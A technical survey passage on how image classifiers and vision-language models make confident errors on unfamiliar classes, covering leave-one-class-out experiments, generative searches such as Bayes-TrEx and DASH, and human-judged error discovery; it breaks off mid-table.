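The exponential form comes from changing the rescaled probabilities as little as possible. Suppose we know the average similarity of a retrained network's answers, Σ q(y)s_y, which measures how strongly it favors similar classes. Many sets of probabilities have the same average, and the one closest to the rescaled probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence has the form above. In our example, the average similarity is 0.30 at β = 0 and about 0.49 at β = 10. It increases with β whenever the scores differ, so each achievable average corresponds to exactly one value of β.

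The researchers also proved that the tilt helps if a retrained network favors similar classes more than the rescaled probabilities do. Some positive β then matches the network's average similarity and brings the prediction as close to the network's as this formula can. Smaller positive values still improve on plain rescaling, as do values slightly above the best one. Far larger values may be worse than no tilt.

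The similarity scores come from the full network, whose final layer has a list of weights for each class. Two classes are similar if their lists point in similar directions. By this measure, which has a maximum of 1, automobiles have a similarity of 0.937 to trucks, 0.922 to ships and 0.919 to airplanes. The researchers then convert these values into scores that sum to one. Because the values are so close together, the tilt is much weaker than in the invented case. With β = 10, truck's share of the multipliers rises only from 0.11, an equal share among nine classes, to 0.15. If the other classes shared the rest equally, this tilt would raise our truck probability from 0.50 to about 0.59 rather than to 0.97.

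Even so, it had a large effect on the one-logit test. The table shows results for networks trained toward the tilted probabilities, and their accuracy on the nine remaining classes.

| Network | Automobiles on the truck side | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 47.2% | 94.35% |
| β = 5 | 76.1% | 94.37% |
| β = 10 | 82.1% | 94.28% |
| β = 15 | 87.8% | 93.78% |
| β = 20 | 98.6% | 77.67% |
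| Retrained | 90.1% | 94.58% |

Such a small tilt may matter so much because the test only records which side of a border each picture falls on, so a slight shift can move many pictures across. At β = 20, the network overshoots the retrained one and misclassifies many pictures of known classes.

Wang and colleagues found that giving each picture its own similarity scores worked worse than using one set of scores for all automobiles, with 65.6 percent on the truck side compared with 82.1 percent. They based each picture's scores on the distance between its features and the average features of each class. One might expect scores for each picture to work better, since a van looks more like a truck than a sports car does.

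The formula is also of limited use for prediction because it needs leftover probabilities and similarity scores computed from the weights of a network trained on the missing class. The makers of a mushroom app that has never included death caps have neither the probabilities nor the weights. They could get similarity scores from another source, such as a botanist or a larger network, but these experiments don't test how well that would work.

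### Consistent labels and sensible labels

In *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, Kotyan, Vargas and Matsuki (2019) left one class out of training to judge the features that networks learn. They reasoned that a network with good features should represent an unfamiliar object as a mixture of familiar ones. A network trained on bears and zebras but not giant pandas might classify a panda as 60 percent "bear" for its body shape and 39 percent "zebra" for its colors.

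In their Raw Zero-Shot test, they leave out each of a dataset's N classes in turn, train a network on the other N − 1, and record the probabilities it outputs for every picture of the missing class. "Zero-shot" usually refers to recognizing a class from a description, without any training examples, but here the network gets no description either. Two metrics summarize the network's outputs, and lower is better for both.

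The Davies–Bouldin Metric (DBM) measures how tightly the outputs cluster. If z_j is the list of probabilities for picture j, G is the average of these lists and n is the number of pictures, then

$$\text{DBM} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert z_j - G \rVert^2}$$

The Amalgam Metric (AM) compares the mixture with a reference. It adds up the outputs over all the pictures to get a total H for each known class. A second network, trained on all N classes, provides the reference total H′ after its probability for the missing class has been removed and the rest rescaled. The metric is the average difference per class:

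$$\text{AM} = \frac{\lVert H' - H \rVert_1}{N - 1}$$

CIFAR-10 has 6,000 pictures per class, so the largest possible AM is about 1,333. Dividing an AM by this maximum gives the share of total probability that would have to move between classes for the two mixtures to match.

| Network | DBM | AM | AM as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 0.43 | 386 | 29% |
| LeNet | 0.54 | 474 | 36% |
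| VGG-16 | 0.61 | 646 | 48% |
| ResNet | 0.64 | 655 | 49% |
| WideResNet | 0.58 | 660 | 50% |

CapsNet, which organizes its units into groups called capsules, did best on both metrics. LeNet, a small and much older network, came second, ahead of six larger ones. Kotyan and colleagues conclude that deeper networks gain accuracy but lose feature quality. They also found that the metrics correlate strongly with how networks respond to adversarial attacks, which are small changes made to a picture to cause errors. Several defenses against these attacks generally improved the scores.

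But a low DBM shows only that the outputs are consistent. A network would get a perfect score of 0 if it labeled every automobile "frog" with 100 percent confidence, or if it gave every automobile the same probability for all nine classes.

The metric also penalizes confidence. If two networks each labeled half of the automobiles "truck" and half "ship", one that was always 100 percent confident would get a DBM of 0.71, while one that always split its probability 60 to 40 between the two labels would get 0.14. Their labels would be identical, so the difference would come entirely from confidence. This may explain part of the effect of label smoothing, one of the defenses, which trains networks to be slightly less than fully confident. Label smoothing lowered the DBM of all eight networks, for example from 0.64 to 0.44 for the AllConv network. It may also have improved AllConv's features,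 but lower confidence alone could produce such a drop.

The AM comes closer to measuring whether labels are sensible, because it has a reference. But that reference is the same set of rescaled probabilities that Wang and colleagues consider too even. A network that confidently labels almost every automobile "truck" could therefore get a worse score than one that spreads its predictions across trucks, ships and cats. Some of the apparent weakness of deeper networks may be the skew that retraining normally produces. Because the AM adds up the results for the pictures before comparing them with the reference, mistakes on individual pictures can also cancel out. The two metrics don't always agree. On the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, a different network scored best on each.

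### Working backward from the wrong label

If similarity decides which class wins, the wrong label should contain information about the true class. Norouzi, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) relied on this in *Zero-Shot Learning by Convex Combination of Semantic Embeddings*. Their method, ConSE, is designed to name objects from missing classes using only an ordinary classifier and a text model.

The text model had processed 5.4 billion words of Wikipedia and assigned each word a list of 500 numbers, called a word vector. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The classifier had trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each picture x, ConSE takes the classifier's top T labels, y₁ to y_T, and averages their word vectors s(y_t), weighted by their probabilities:

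$$f(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x)\, s(y_t)$$

Z is the sum of the T probabilities. ConSE then picks the missing class whose word vector points in the direction closest to f(x). If a picture gets 60 percent "lion" and 40 percent "tiger", f(x) lies between the vectors for those two words. The vector for "liger", a cross between a lion and a tiger, probably lies there too, so ConSE could give the right answer even though the classifier was never trained on ligers.

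The researchers tested it on pictures from missing classes at various distances from the known ones in ImageNet's tree of categories. The results below use the top ten labels.

| Possible answers | Number of answers | First answer correct | Correct answer in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing classes within two steps of a known class | 1,589 | 9.4% | 24.7% |
| The same, plus all known classes | 2,589 | 0.3% | 17.0% |
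| Missing classes within three steps | 7,860 | 2.7% | 7.8% |
| All missing classes | 20,841 | 1.4% | 3.9% |

Random guessing among 1,589 answers would be right about 0.06 percent of the time, so the classifier's outputs contain a lot of information about classes it has never seen. Most of that information is in the winning label. When Norouzi and colleagues used only that label, the first answer was still correct 9.3 percent of the time. The other nine labels helped a little more with longer lists of answers. With all ten labels, the top 20 answers included the correct one 41.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.7 percent using the winning label alone.

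The researchers' hand-picked examples suggest why the lower-ranked labels add so little. For a picture of a Steller sea lion, the classifier ranked "sea lion" first, followed by "carpenter's plane", "cowboy boot" and "loggerhead turtle". For a golden hamster, it ranked "hamster" first and "broccoli" second. These lists don't look much like the meaningful mixtures that Kotyan and colleagues had in mind.

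ConSE's accuracy is hard to use as evidence about confusions because the 9.4 percent combines two kinds of case, both of which appear in the same examples. The classifier's first labels for the Steller sea lion and the golden hamster, "sea lion" and "hamster," were correct but less specific than they could have been. Labeling a death cap "field mushroom" is wrong at any level of detail.

Although 90.6 percent of ConSE's labels were wrong, some of the errors may still have been reasonable. ConSE has to choose among close relatives of the winning class, and for the sea lion its top answers included the Californian, Australian and South American species along with the correct one. Word vectors are also based on how people write about things, which is a poor guide to telling sea lion species apart in a photograph.

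ConSE's accuracy falls to 0.3 percent when the known classes are allowed as answers. If the classifier is nearly certain of "sea lion", the average word vector is almost identical to the vector for "sea lion", so ConSE answers "sea lion". The wrong label helps identify a missing class only after something else has established that the class is missing.

### Removing the nearest class as well

A missing class may have no close relative among the known ones. Socher, Ganjoo and colleagues (2013), in *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer*, tested this by leaving out two CIFAR-10 classes at a time. Their system converted a picture's features into a word vector instead of choosing among fixed labels. It learned this conversion from the eight remaining classes, so that pictures of dogs landed near the word "dog".

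When the researchers left cats and trucks out of the training data, pictures of cats landed mostly near "dog" and "horse", and very far from "car" and "ship". The system could then tell cats from trucks by checking whether a picture was closer to the word "cat" or "truck". Across the pairs of missing classes that the researchers plotted, accuracy on this kind of choice was above 80 percent, and it reached 90 percent at best. When they left out cats and dogs, the system did little better than guessing. Their explanation is that the system had learned where to place cats from pictures of dogs, and trucks from pictures of cars, but without cats and dogs, none of the other eight classes was similar enough to help.

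This is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison changes two things at once. Leaving out dogs removes the class most similar to cats, and it also changes the task from "cat or truck?" to "cat or dog?", which is harder for any system. A test that separates the two effects could leave out cats, dogs and trucks together, then check whether the system can tell cats from trucks. If it failed, the cause would be the loss of dogs. The published result shows that transfer can fail, but not how much of the failure comes from leaving out the similar class.

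Even with that caveat, the label a missing class receives depends on which other classes the classifier knows. Without trucks in the training data, the classifier would have to give automobiles another label, perhaps ship or airplane, which came next in Wang and colleagues' similarity scores. Adding or removing one known class may therefore change how the system mislabels many missing ones.

All these experiments derive similarity from pictures, network weights or text. Kotyan and colleagues compare their mixtures to the way children describe new animals in terms of familiar ones, but they report no tests on children or adults. Most people would probably also choose "truck" for an automobile if limited to the other nine CIFAR-10 labels. However, a person would recognize the automobile, know that the right answer was unavailable and look for the nearest substitute, while the retrained network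 has never learned what an automobile is. Beavers would make a more informative test than automobiles, because CIFAR-100 offers several plausible substitutes, and people might well prefer "otter" to "shrew".

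## Finding failures by sampling from a generative model

A leave-one-class-out experiment tests a classifier only on pictures that someone has already collected, so it may miss many of the classifier's confident errors. Researchers can search more widely with a generative model, which learns from a set of pictures and produces new ones like them. They steer the model toward pictures that the classifier labels with high confidence, then look at what those pictures show. Bayes-TrEx, built by Booth and colleagues, works this way. Later researchers have used newer generative models, and some have used generated pictures to search billions of real ones.

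### How Bayes-TrEx works

The search starts with choosing a data distribution, p(x), and a target confidence, such as 100 percent for "ankle boot". The distribution determines what kinds of pictures can turn up and how likely each one is.

Booth and colleagues wrote the distribution by hand for CLEVR's scenes of simple shapes. For digits and clothing, they trained a generator, g, which turns a list of five random numbers, z, into a 784-pixel picture, x = g(z). Searching over z is much easier than searching over pixels, and it mostly avoids unrecognizable pictures.

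Ideally, the researchers would draw pictures from p(x) on the condition that the confidence is exactly 100 percent. But almost no pictures meet an exact condition, and if all the others have a weight of zero, the search has no way to tell whether it is getting closer. Booth and colleagues relax the condition by treating the target as a noisy reading, u, of the classifier's confidence. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve, and has standard deviation σ. If f_i(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to label i and the target is 1, Bayes' rule gives

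$$p(z \mid u = 1) \;\propto\; p(z)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(1 - f_i(g(z))\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The factor p(z) favors pictures that the generator produces often, and the exponential favors pictures whose confidence is close to the target. All the experiments used σ = 0.05. At 90 percent confidence, the exponent is −0.1² / (2 × 0.05²) = −2, so the weight is about 0.14 of its maximum.

| Confidence in the target label | Relative weight |
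|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 99% | 0.98 |
| 95% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.0003 |
| 50% | about 2 × 10⁻²² |

A picture with 50 percent confidence has practically no chance of appearing. One with 90 percent can appear if it is typical enough. For example, if its p(z) is ten times as high as that of a picture with 100 percent confidence, it is 1.4 times as likely to appear (10 × 0.14).

The formula assigns a weight to every z, but nobody can compute it for all of them. Bayes-TrEx therefore uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the possible values and visits those with high weights more often. In the simplest version, each step makes a small random change to z, produces the new picture and runs the classifier on it. The search moves to the new z if the weight has gone up. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one. A move from 95 to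 90 percent confidence, with p(z) unchanged, has a probability of 0.14 / 0.61, or about 22 percent. Occasionally accepting a lower weight helps the search avoid getting stuck.

Booth and colleagues used this version for CLEVR. For digits and clothing, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which also takes into account how the weight changes in each direction. They drew 500 samples per search for CLEVR and 2,000 for the others, then looked at the resulting images. Drawing the samples for one search therefore took between half an hour and a little over an hour on one graphics card.

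The method can also search for pictures that a classifier splits evenly between two labels. It found them for 38 of the 45 pairs of digits and 28 of the 45 pairs of clothing classes. Pictures between 8 and 9 showed the lower loop of the 8 shrinking to a stroke. Between T-shirts and trousers, even pictures that the classifier labeled "T-shirt" with 90 percent confidence tended to have two legs.

The pictures that evenly split the classifier's probability came from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generator that tends to produce blurry pictures. The same search rarely worked with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces sharper pictures because it trains against a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. To find out whether the GAN was the obstacle, the researchers trained a classifier to split its probability between two digits. With this classifier,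 the search succeeded for all ten pairs they tried. They concluded that ordinary classifiers rarely give ambiguous answers for sharp, realistic pictures.

### When the generator lacks a class

In one set of experiments, the classifier had trained on all ten classes of digits or clothing, but Booth and colleagues trained the generator, a GAN, on only nine. They then searched the GAN's output for pictures that the classifier confidently assigned to the tenth class. They repeated this, leaving out each class in turn.

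| Label from the classifier | What the pictures showed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6s |
| 1 | Thin 8s |
| 2 | 0s |
| 4 | Certain styles of 6 and 9 |
| Ankle boot | Sneakers |
| Sneaker | Ankle boots |
| Bag | Chunky shoes |

The average confidence was between 95 and 99 percent for every digit. For clothing, it ranged from 89 percent for "pullover" to 97 percent for "ankle boot", excluding trousers, for which the search failed. The classifier may seldom mistake anything for trousers, which have an unusual shape, but a poor search could also explain the failure.

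The search for false cubes in CLEVR was of the same kind, and the researchers also searched for false spheres and cylinders. Some of these errors were harder to find. When they searched scenes without cylinders for ones the classifier labeled as containing two cylinders, its average confidence was only 54.5 percent.

Booth and colleagues call the digit errors intuitive and suggest that a person might make the same ones. They say most of the clothing errors are between similar classes, except for the chunky shoes, which they find less intuitive. But both a person and this classifier can answer "8" when shown a thin 8. If most people would still call a particular picture a 1, it is doubtful that the picture shows an 8.

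Each CLEVR scene comes with a list of its objects, but a generated digit has no correct label to check against. We know only that the GAN trained without any 4s, and it could still draw a 9 with an open top that anyone would read as a 4. Some of the most "human-like" errors may therefore be correct answers.

### When the classifier lacks classes

In another set of experiments, Booth and colleagues included classes that the classifier had never trained on. For CLEVR, they added cones as the new class and removed the target shape from the scenes. They found scenes that the classifier labeled as containing one cube, with an average confidence of 98 percent, and confirmed by deleting objects that it was mistaking cones for cubes. It also mistook cones for cylinders and spheres, with average confidences of 96 and 97 percent.

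The object responsible for an error was sometimes hard to identify. For one scene where the classifier wrongly reported a sphere, the researchers used a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affect the output. It mainly highlighted a red cone and a blue cylinder, but removing either one made no difference. The cause was a gray cone that the map had barely highlighted.

These experiments also included the classifiers with five known classes. One of these classifiers labeled bags as sandals, shirts and ankle boots. For digits, few of the errors looked reasonable to the researchers, yet the search reached an average confidence of 98 to 99.5 percent for each of the five known labels. Missing digits can therefore get any of these labels with high confidence, including labels that don't seem to fit.

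However, this doesn't show which label a missing class usually gets. Bayes-TrEx starts with a label and finds pictures that get it, whereas a leave-one-class-out experiment starts with bags and records their labels. Suppose a generator produces only bags, and a classifier labels 900 of every 1,000 "shirt" and 10 "ankle boot", all with 99 percent confidence. A search for each label would return 2,000 pictures of bags, and the two sets wouldn't show that one error is 90 times as common as the other.

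The researchers could estimate how common each error is by sampling pictures from the generator without steering it and counting the labels the classifier assigns. But the errors may be more or less common among generated pictures than among real ones.

Booth and colleagues came closest to a count in an experiment on domain adaptation, which means adjusting a classifier to a new kind of picture. They trained one classifier on photographs of house numbers and adapted another to handwritten digits without using the digits' labels. The adapted classifier was more accurate on handwritten digits overall, at 71 percent to the other's 61. But when they generated pictures that each classifier labeled with high confidence and checked ten per label by hand, the adapted one was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the other.

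They conclude that adaptation made the classifier more overconfident. Since each percentage comes from only 100 pictures, a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance. It is also unclear how well the ten pictures for each label represent all the pictures that get that label with high confidence.

### Comparison with the test set

Developers usually look for errors in a test set, labeled pictures that they keep out of training. Booth and colleagues counted the confident errors in two such sets, meaning wrong answers with at least 85 percent confidence. They found 84 among the 10,000 test pictures in MNIST and 802 among the 10,000 in Fashion-MNIST.

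The researchers inspected all 84 digits and judged that 60 had the wrong label in the dataset. They also inspected 93 of the clothing pictures, ten per class except for trousers, which had three, and judged 42 to be mislabeled. (A caption in the appendix gives 52, but a table lists 51 genuine classifier errors, which leaves 42.) Genuine errors ranged from none of the three trousers to all ten ankle boots, so the overall share may not hold for all 802.

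The same problem affects searches of much newer systems. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) collected failures of a vision-language model, a system that answers questions about pictures in text. People checked 100 of them and found only 45 clear model errors. In 37 cases, the picture contradicted the stored answer, and the other 18 were ambiguous. The paper's remedy is to have three language models answer each question without access to the stored answer, and to keep a case only if the majority answer matches the stored one.

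CLEVR's test set has no mislabeled scenes, but the classifier made few confident errors on it. In 15,000 test pictures, Booth and colleagues found 28 confident errors across four targets, and none in which the classifier falsely reported two cylinders. Bayes-TrEx produced some scenes that caused that error, although the classifier's average confidence was low.

They also point out that an ordinary confusion matrix, a table of how often each class gets each label, showed no bags labeled as ankle boots. However, the paper does not specify whether the matrix is for the classifier trained on five classes or the one trained on ten. If it is for the ten-class classifier, which had trained on bags and could label them correctly, the matrix would not be expected to show the error. A fairer comparison would be to show the test set's real bags to the classifier that had never trained on bags. If it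 labeled some of them "ankle boot", the researchers could have found the error without a generator.

### How much the generator distorts the pictures

Booth and colleagues judged for themselves which errors were reasonable by looking at selected pictures. Neither the paper nor its appendices report a study in which other people labeled the pictures, so it is unclear whether others would find the same errors intuitive or even recognize the objects.

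The GAN that produced the five missing kinds of clothing scored 33.1 on a standard measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better. That was the worst score of all the GANs in the paper, and the GAN that produced the five missing digits scored 13.5. A picture from the clothing GAN that the classifier labels "sandal" might therefore be a strange-looking bag, or a blend of a bag and a sneaker.

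In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) measured how often this kind of problem occurs. They compared VAEs, GANs and diffusion models, which produce pictures by gradually removing noise. For each generator, they started with a picture the classifier labeled correctly and changed its latent vector until the label became wrong. Two people then looked at each resulting picture and chose the class it showed, or marked it as invalid. In total, 364 people took part.

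The table below shows results for the larger of two step sizes. The last column is the share of apparent errors that people checking them judged to be valid pictures of the original class.

| Pictures | Generator | Apparent errors | Valid pictures | Valid and still the original class | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | VAE | 99 | 73 | 36 | 36% |
| MNIST digits | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
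| MNIST digits | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 12 | 4 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| ImageNet pizzas | VAE | 25 | 20 | 15 | 60% |
| ImageNet pizzas | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 | 44% |
| ImageNet pizzas | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

Fewer than half of the apparent errors on digits were real with every generator. Diffusion models did much better on photographs than on digits, perhaps because they were originally trained on color images and had to be adapted to grayscale.

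These percentages don't apply directly to Bayes-TrEx. Maryam and colleagues stopped as soon as the label changed, so their pictures tend to lie near the border between two classes, where people are also likely to change their answers. Bayes-TrEx searches for high-confidence images and favors typical latent vectors. But both methods rely on the generator to keep the true class fixed, and these results suggest it often doesn't.

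Favoring typical latent vectors seems to help. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) tested this by pulling latent vectors toward the center of their range. People accepted 11 of 25 generated digits (44 percent) as valid examples of their intended class without this restriction, and 80 percent with a moderate one. The check was small, with two assessors. But a tighter restriction should make the search less likely to find unusual pictures, which are often the reason for searching.

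### Pictures that divide two classifiers

Researchers can avoid relying on the generator's intended class by comparing two classifiers. If the classifiers label the same picture differently, at least one must be wrong, whatever the picture shows. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) searched for such pictures and then asked people to label them.

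They used four ImageNet classifiers with adversarial training, which makes a network resist small, deliberate changes to a picture. For each pair of classifiers, they chose two of eight classes, such as lion and garbage truck, and searched for pictures that one classifier labeled A and the other B. If f and h are the two classifiers' probabilities, the search minimizes

$$-\log f(A \mid x) - \log h(B \mid x)$$

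This is close to zero only when both classifiers are highly confident but choose different labels. The pictures came from BigGAN, a large generator trained on ImageNet. In each round, the search produced 22 variations, measured how strongly the classifiers disagreed on each one, and used the results to choose the next 22. The search needed only the classifiers' outputs, so it could also work on systems whose inner workings are hidden.

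The researchers selected 1,008 pictures and showed each to ten of their 60 participants, who chose between the two labels. The majority answer of the other nine people predicted a participant's choice 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time. The classifiers matched the participants' choices only 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. Even when all ten people agreed on a picture, the classifiers did no better than chance.

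Each choice must match exactly one of the two classifiers, so the average across all four has to be about 50 percent. One classifier could still do much better than the rest. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier matched them 85.5 to 87.9 percent of the time. The informative finding is therefore that none of the four did much better than the others.

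The same classifiers did considerably better on pictures the researchers had made so that other pairs of classifiers would disagree, matching people 64.6 to 72.0 percent of the time. Another 17 classifiers that were not used in the search matched people 67.3 percent of the time on average, while two people looking at the same picture agreed 81.3 percent of the time. This suggests that a search aimed at one classifier mostly finds that classifier's peculiarities. Bayes-TrEx also targets a single classifier, so the strangest errors it finds may be a poor guide to how similar classifiers behave, or to how human-like the classifier is on ordinary pictures.

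All of these classifiers had trained on both labels that people could choose, so the experiment doesn't cover missing classes. Researchers could use the same approach to study them by training two classifiers on data that leaves out one class, generating pictures of that class that the two classifiers label differently, and asking people to choose from the labels in the training data.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used a similar search to find pictures of digits that people disagree about. They steered a diffusion model toward pictures that one classifier rated equally likely to be either of two digits, or that two classifiers confidently labeled as different digits. Participants could choose any of the ten digits for each picture. After removing unreliable participants, the researchers had 116,715 responses from 246 people to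 19,943 pictures.

For close to 80 percent of the pictures, at least 80 percent of the responses were one or both of the target digits. This suggests that the classifiers' borders tend to lie between digits that people also see in the picture. But the classifiers were poor at predicting how much people would disagree. The correlation between one network's uncertainty and people's was only 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. Training the network on people's responses raised the correlation to 0.74.

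### Searching real photographs

A generated picture may be unlike anything a camera would capture. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) reduces this problem by using generated pictures only as search queries, to find real pictures in which a vision-language model reports seeing an object that isn't there. The model must answer yes or no to "Can you see a leopard in this image?" or the same question about another object.

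For each object, a language model first writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might fool the vision-language model. A diffusion model turns them into pictures, and the search adjusts its inputs, C, to minimize

$$-\log p_{\text{yes}}(C) - \log\big(1 - p_{\text{det}}(C)\big)$$

Here p_yes is the probability that the model answers "yes", and p_det is a separate object detector's confidence that the object is present. Without the second term, the easiest way to get a "yes" would be to draw a leopard. A picture without a leopard might give p_yes = 0.9 and p_det = 0.05, for a total of 0.16. A picture of a leopard might give 0.99 and 0.9, for a total of 2.31, so the search would prefer the first picture.

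The researchers then use each generated picture to retrieve 20 similar ones from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of pictures from the web. They keep the pictures where the model answers "yes" but the detector finds no sign of the object. For each picture they keep, they retrieve another 50 similar ones and test them too. If the error keeps occurring, it is probably systematic. Finally, they group similar pictures into clusters.

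They ran this on three models and 380 objects, along with a version that searched with the written descriptions alone. Together, the two versions found about 950,000 pictures in more than 19,000 clusters. Generated pictures were better queries than the descriptions, leading to 221,700 false reports for PaliGemma, one of the three models, compared with 99,300.

Many errors had an obvious source. PaliGemma wrongly detected fireboats in pictures of water cannons, cellos in pictures of sheet music, and ptarmigans (a kind of mountain bird) in pictures of bare mountainsides. Others are much harder to explain, such as leopards in pictures of beads, sausages in pictures of baobab trees, and apples in pictures of colorful rubber boots. The generated queries found more of these unexpected errors because the search could drift far from the original descriptions, whereas a language model's list of plausible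 confusions is unlikely to include apples and rubber boots.

Augustin and colleagues checked 3,800 pictures from PaliGemma's results with generated queries, ten for each object. The object was present in 5.2 percent and 7.8 percent were ambiguous, leaving 87 percent as genuine errors. That share is much higher than in the digit and CIFAR-10 searches of Maryam and colleagues. It is also higher than in POPE, an existing benchmark, where 25.5 percent of PaliGemma's 137 supposed false reports were correct and another 22.6 percent were ambiguous.

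The check also roughly compares the model with people, since the labelers and the model answered the same question about the same pictures. The labelers did not see the object in 87 percent of them. But the search had selected pictures that fooled the model, so this doesn't show how often the model and people would disagree in general.

The pictures also fooled other models, but at very different rates. On average, they fooled a model that uses CLIP, a common image-processing component, 60 percent of the time, and an otherwise identical model with a different component 43 percent of the time. They fooled Llama 3.2-VL only 11 percent of the time. Size made almost no difference, as the rate was 19 percent for the version of Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters and 18 percent for the one with 72 billion. All of these models are now well behind the best available, so the rates are mainly useful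 for comparing them with one another.

When the researchers asked PaliGemma questions in the form used in its training, such as "Is a leopard in the image?", it answered "yes" for only 31 percent of the pictures that had fooled it before. Some of its errors may therefore depend more on how the question is worded than on what the model can recognize.

To build a harder benchmark, Augustin and colleagues selected 1,341 pictures that fooled two more models and that two people agreed did not contain the object. PaliGemma 2 correctly answered "no" to 40.9 percent of them, compared with 97.3 percent on POPE. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "no" to 76.7 percent. The whole benchmark also includes pictures that do contain the objects. Training the original PaliGemma on other pictures from the search raised its accuracy on the whole benchmark from 56.4 to 68.0 percent, but lowered its accuracy on POPE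 from 87.2 to 86.4 percent.

DASH and Bayes-TrEx show different things about missing classes, because the vision-language models that DASH tests have no fixed list of labels and can always give the correct answer, "no". Their errors are therefore more like those of the classifier trained on all ten kinds of clothing than those of the one trained without bags. DASH also counts every "yes", however low its probability, so its totals don't measure how many unknown unknowns meet a given confidence threshold.

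Some indirect evidence suggests that unfamiliar objects are a particular problem. When the researchers grouped objects by how often they appear in OpenImages, a large dataset on which PaliGemma had trained, they found the most false reports for the rarest objects, with an average of 506 pictures per object. The other two models showed the same trend, although they had not trained on that dataset. In these errors the model reports a rare object that isn't there, whereas a classifier with a missing class labels an unfamiliar object as a familiar one.

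Augustin and colleagues note that a search of real pictures may also find one error but too few similar pictures to establish a pattern, because even a collection this large has few examples of some kinds of picture. Generators avoid this problem. It is probably most common for rare objects, which training sets are also likely to lack.

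## Finding failures with human judges

A confident wrong answer looks the same in a classifier's output as a confident right one. Bayes-TrEx can partly get around this by leaving the target class out of the pictures it searches. With ordinary photographs or web pages, a person has to supply the true label. This takes time and money, so researchers have developed ways to choose which inputs people should check.

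### Why confidence is a poor guide

Developers usually ask people to check the inputs on which a classifier is least confident. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a model that identifies cats in photographs. A person checks a photograph only if the model's confidence is low. This finds plenty of errors, but they are "known unknowns", meaning errors on inputs already flagged as uncertain.

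Checking inputs at random doesn't work well either if the important errors are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a classifier that looks for hate speech on web pages and is right 95 percent of the time. If 1 page in 1,000 contains hate speech, then 20,000 pages include 20 hateful ones, and the classifier misses one of them. To find it, people would have to check about 20,000 pages. They would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had labeled as hate speech.

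### Paying people to find errors

Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to look for pages the classifier would mislabel. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and had trusted judges check the pages the workers submitted.

The design took several attempts. At first, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's answer immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier labeled as hate speech, because these were easier to find. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The researchers therefore split the task in two, one for each type of error, and paid more for errors the classifier made with more confidence. A worker could earn up to 50 cents for a page that the classifier got wrong with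 nearly 100 percent confidence.

For comparison, students checked pages sampled evenly across all levels of classifier confidence and found errors in 9 percent of the pages for hate speech and 16 percent for adult content. Among the workers' submissions, the error rates were 27 percent and just over 25 percent. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier was 100 percent confident that the page was harmless. However, workers could see the classifier's answer before submitting a page, so the percentages for their submissions leave out any pages they tried and discarded.

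The errors also seemed to follow patterns. The researchers trained a new model to distinguish the hateful pages the classifier had missed from the harmless pages it had flagged. The new model did well, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. But it did poorly on the students' examples, so the two methods probably find different kinds of error.

### Choosing what to check

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave people a simpler job. An algorithm selects inputs from a fixed collection, and a person supplies only the true label. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) points out that searches of this kind combine a utility function, which defines how much each discovery is worth, with a method for maximizing it. Here, the utility of checking input x is

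$$u(x) = \mathbb{1}[y \neq c] - \gamma \cdot \text{cost}(x)$$

The first term is 1 if the true label y differs from the classifier's label c, and 0 otherwise. In the experiment with photographs, γ was 0.2 and the cost of every check was set to 1, so finding an error scored 0.8 and checking a correct answer scored −0.2.

The search starts with one label for which errors would be harmful, such as "cat", and keeps only the inputs that the classifier gives this label with more than 65 percent confidence. An algorithm then divides these inputs into partitions with similar features and similar confidence, on the theory that the classifier probably labeled them for similar reasons. Each partition has a short description, such as the presence of certain image patches. The algorithm repeatedly picks the description that covers the most remaining inputs relative to a penalty. The penalty is larger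 for long descriptions and varied partitions, and smaller for partitions far from the others.

Choosing which partition to check next is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler has to divide coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might pay better. The algorithm first checks one input from each partition. After that, it picks the partition with the highest value of

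$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n_i}}$$

where ū_i is the average utility from partition i so far, n_i is the number of inputs checked there, and N is the number checked in total. The second term is a bonus for partitions with few checks. The numbers below are invented.

| Partition | Checked | Errors | Average utility | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
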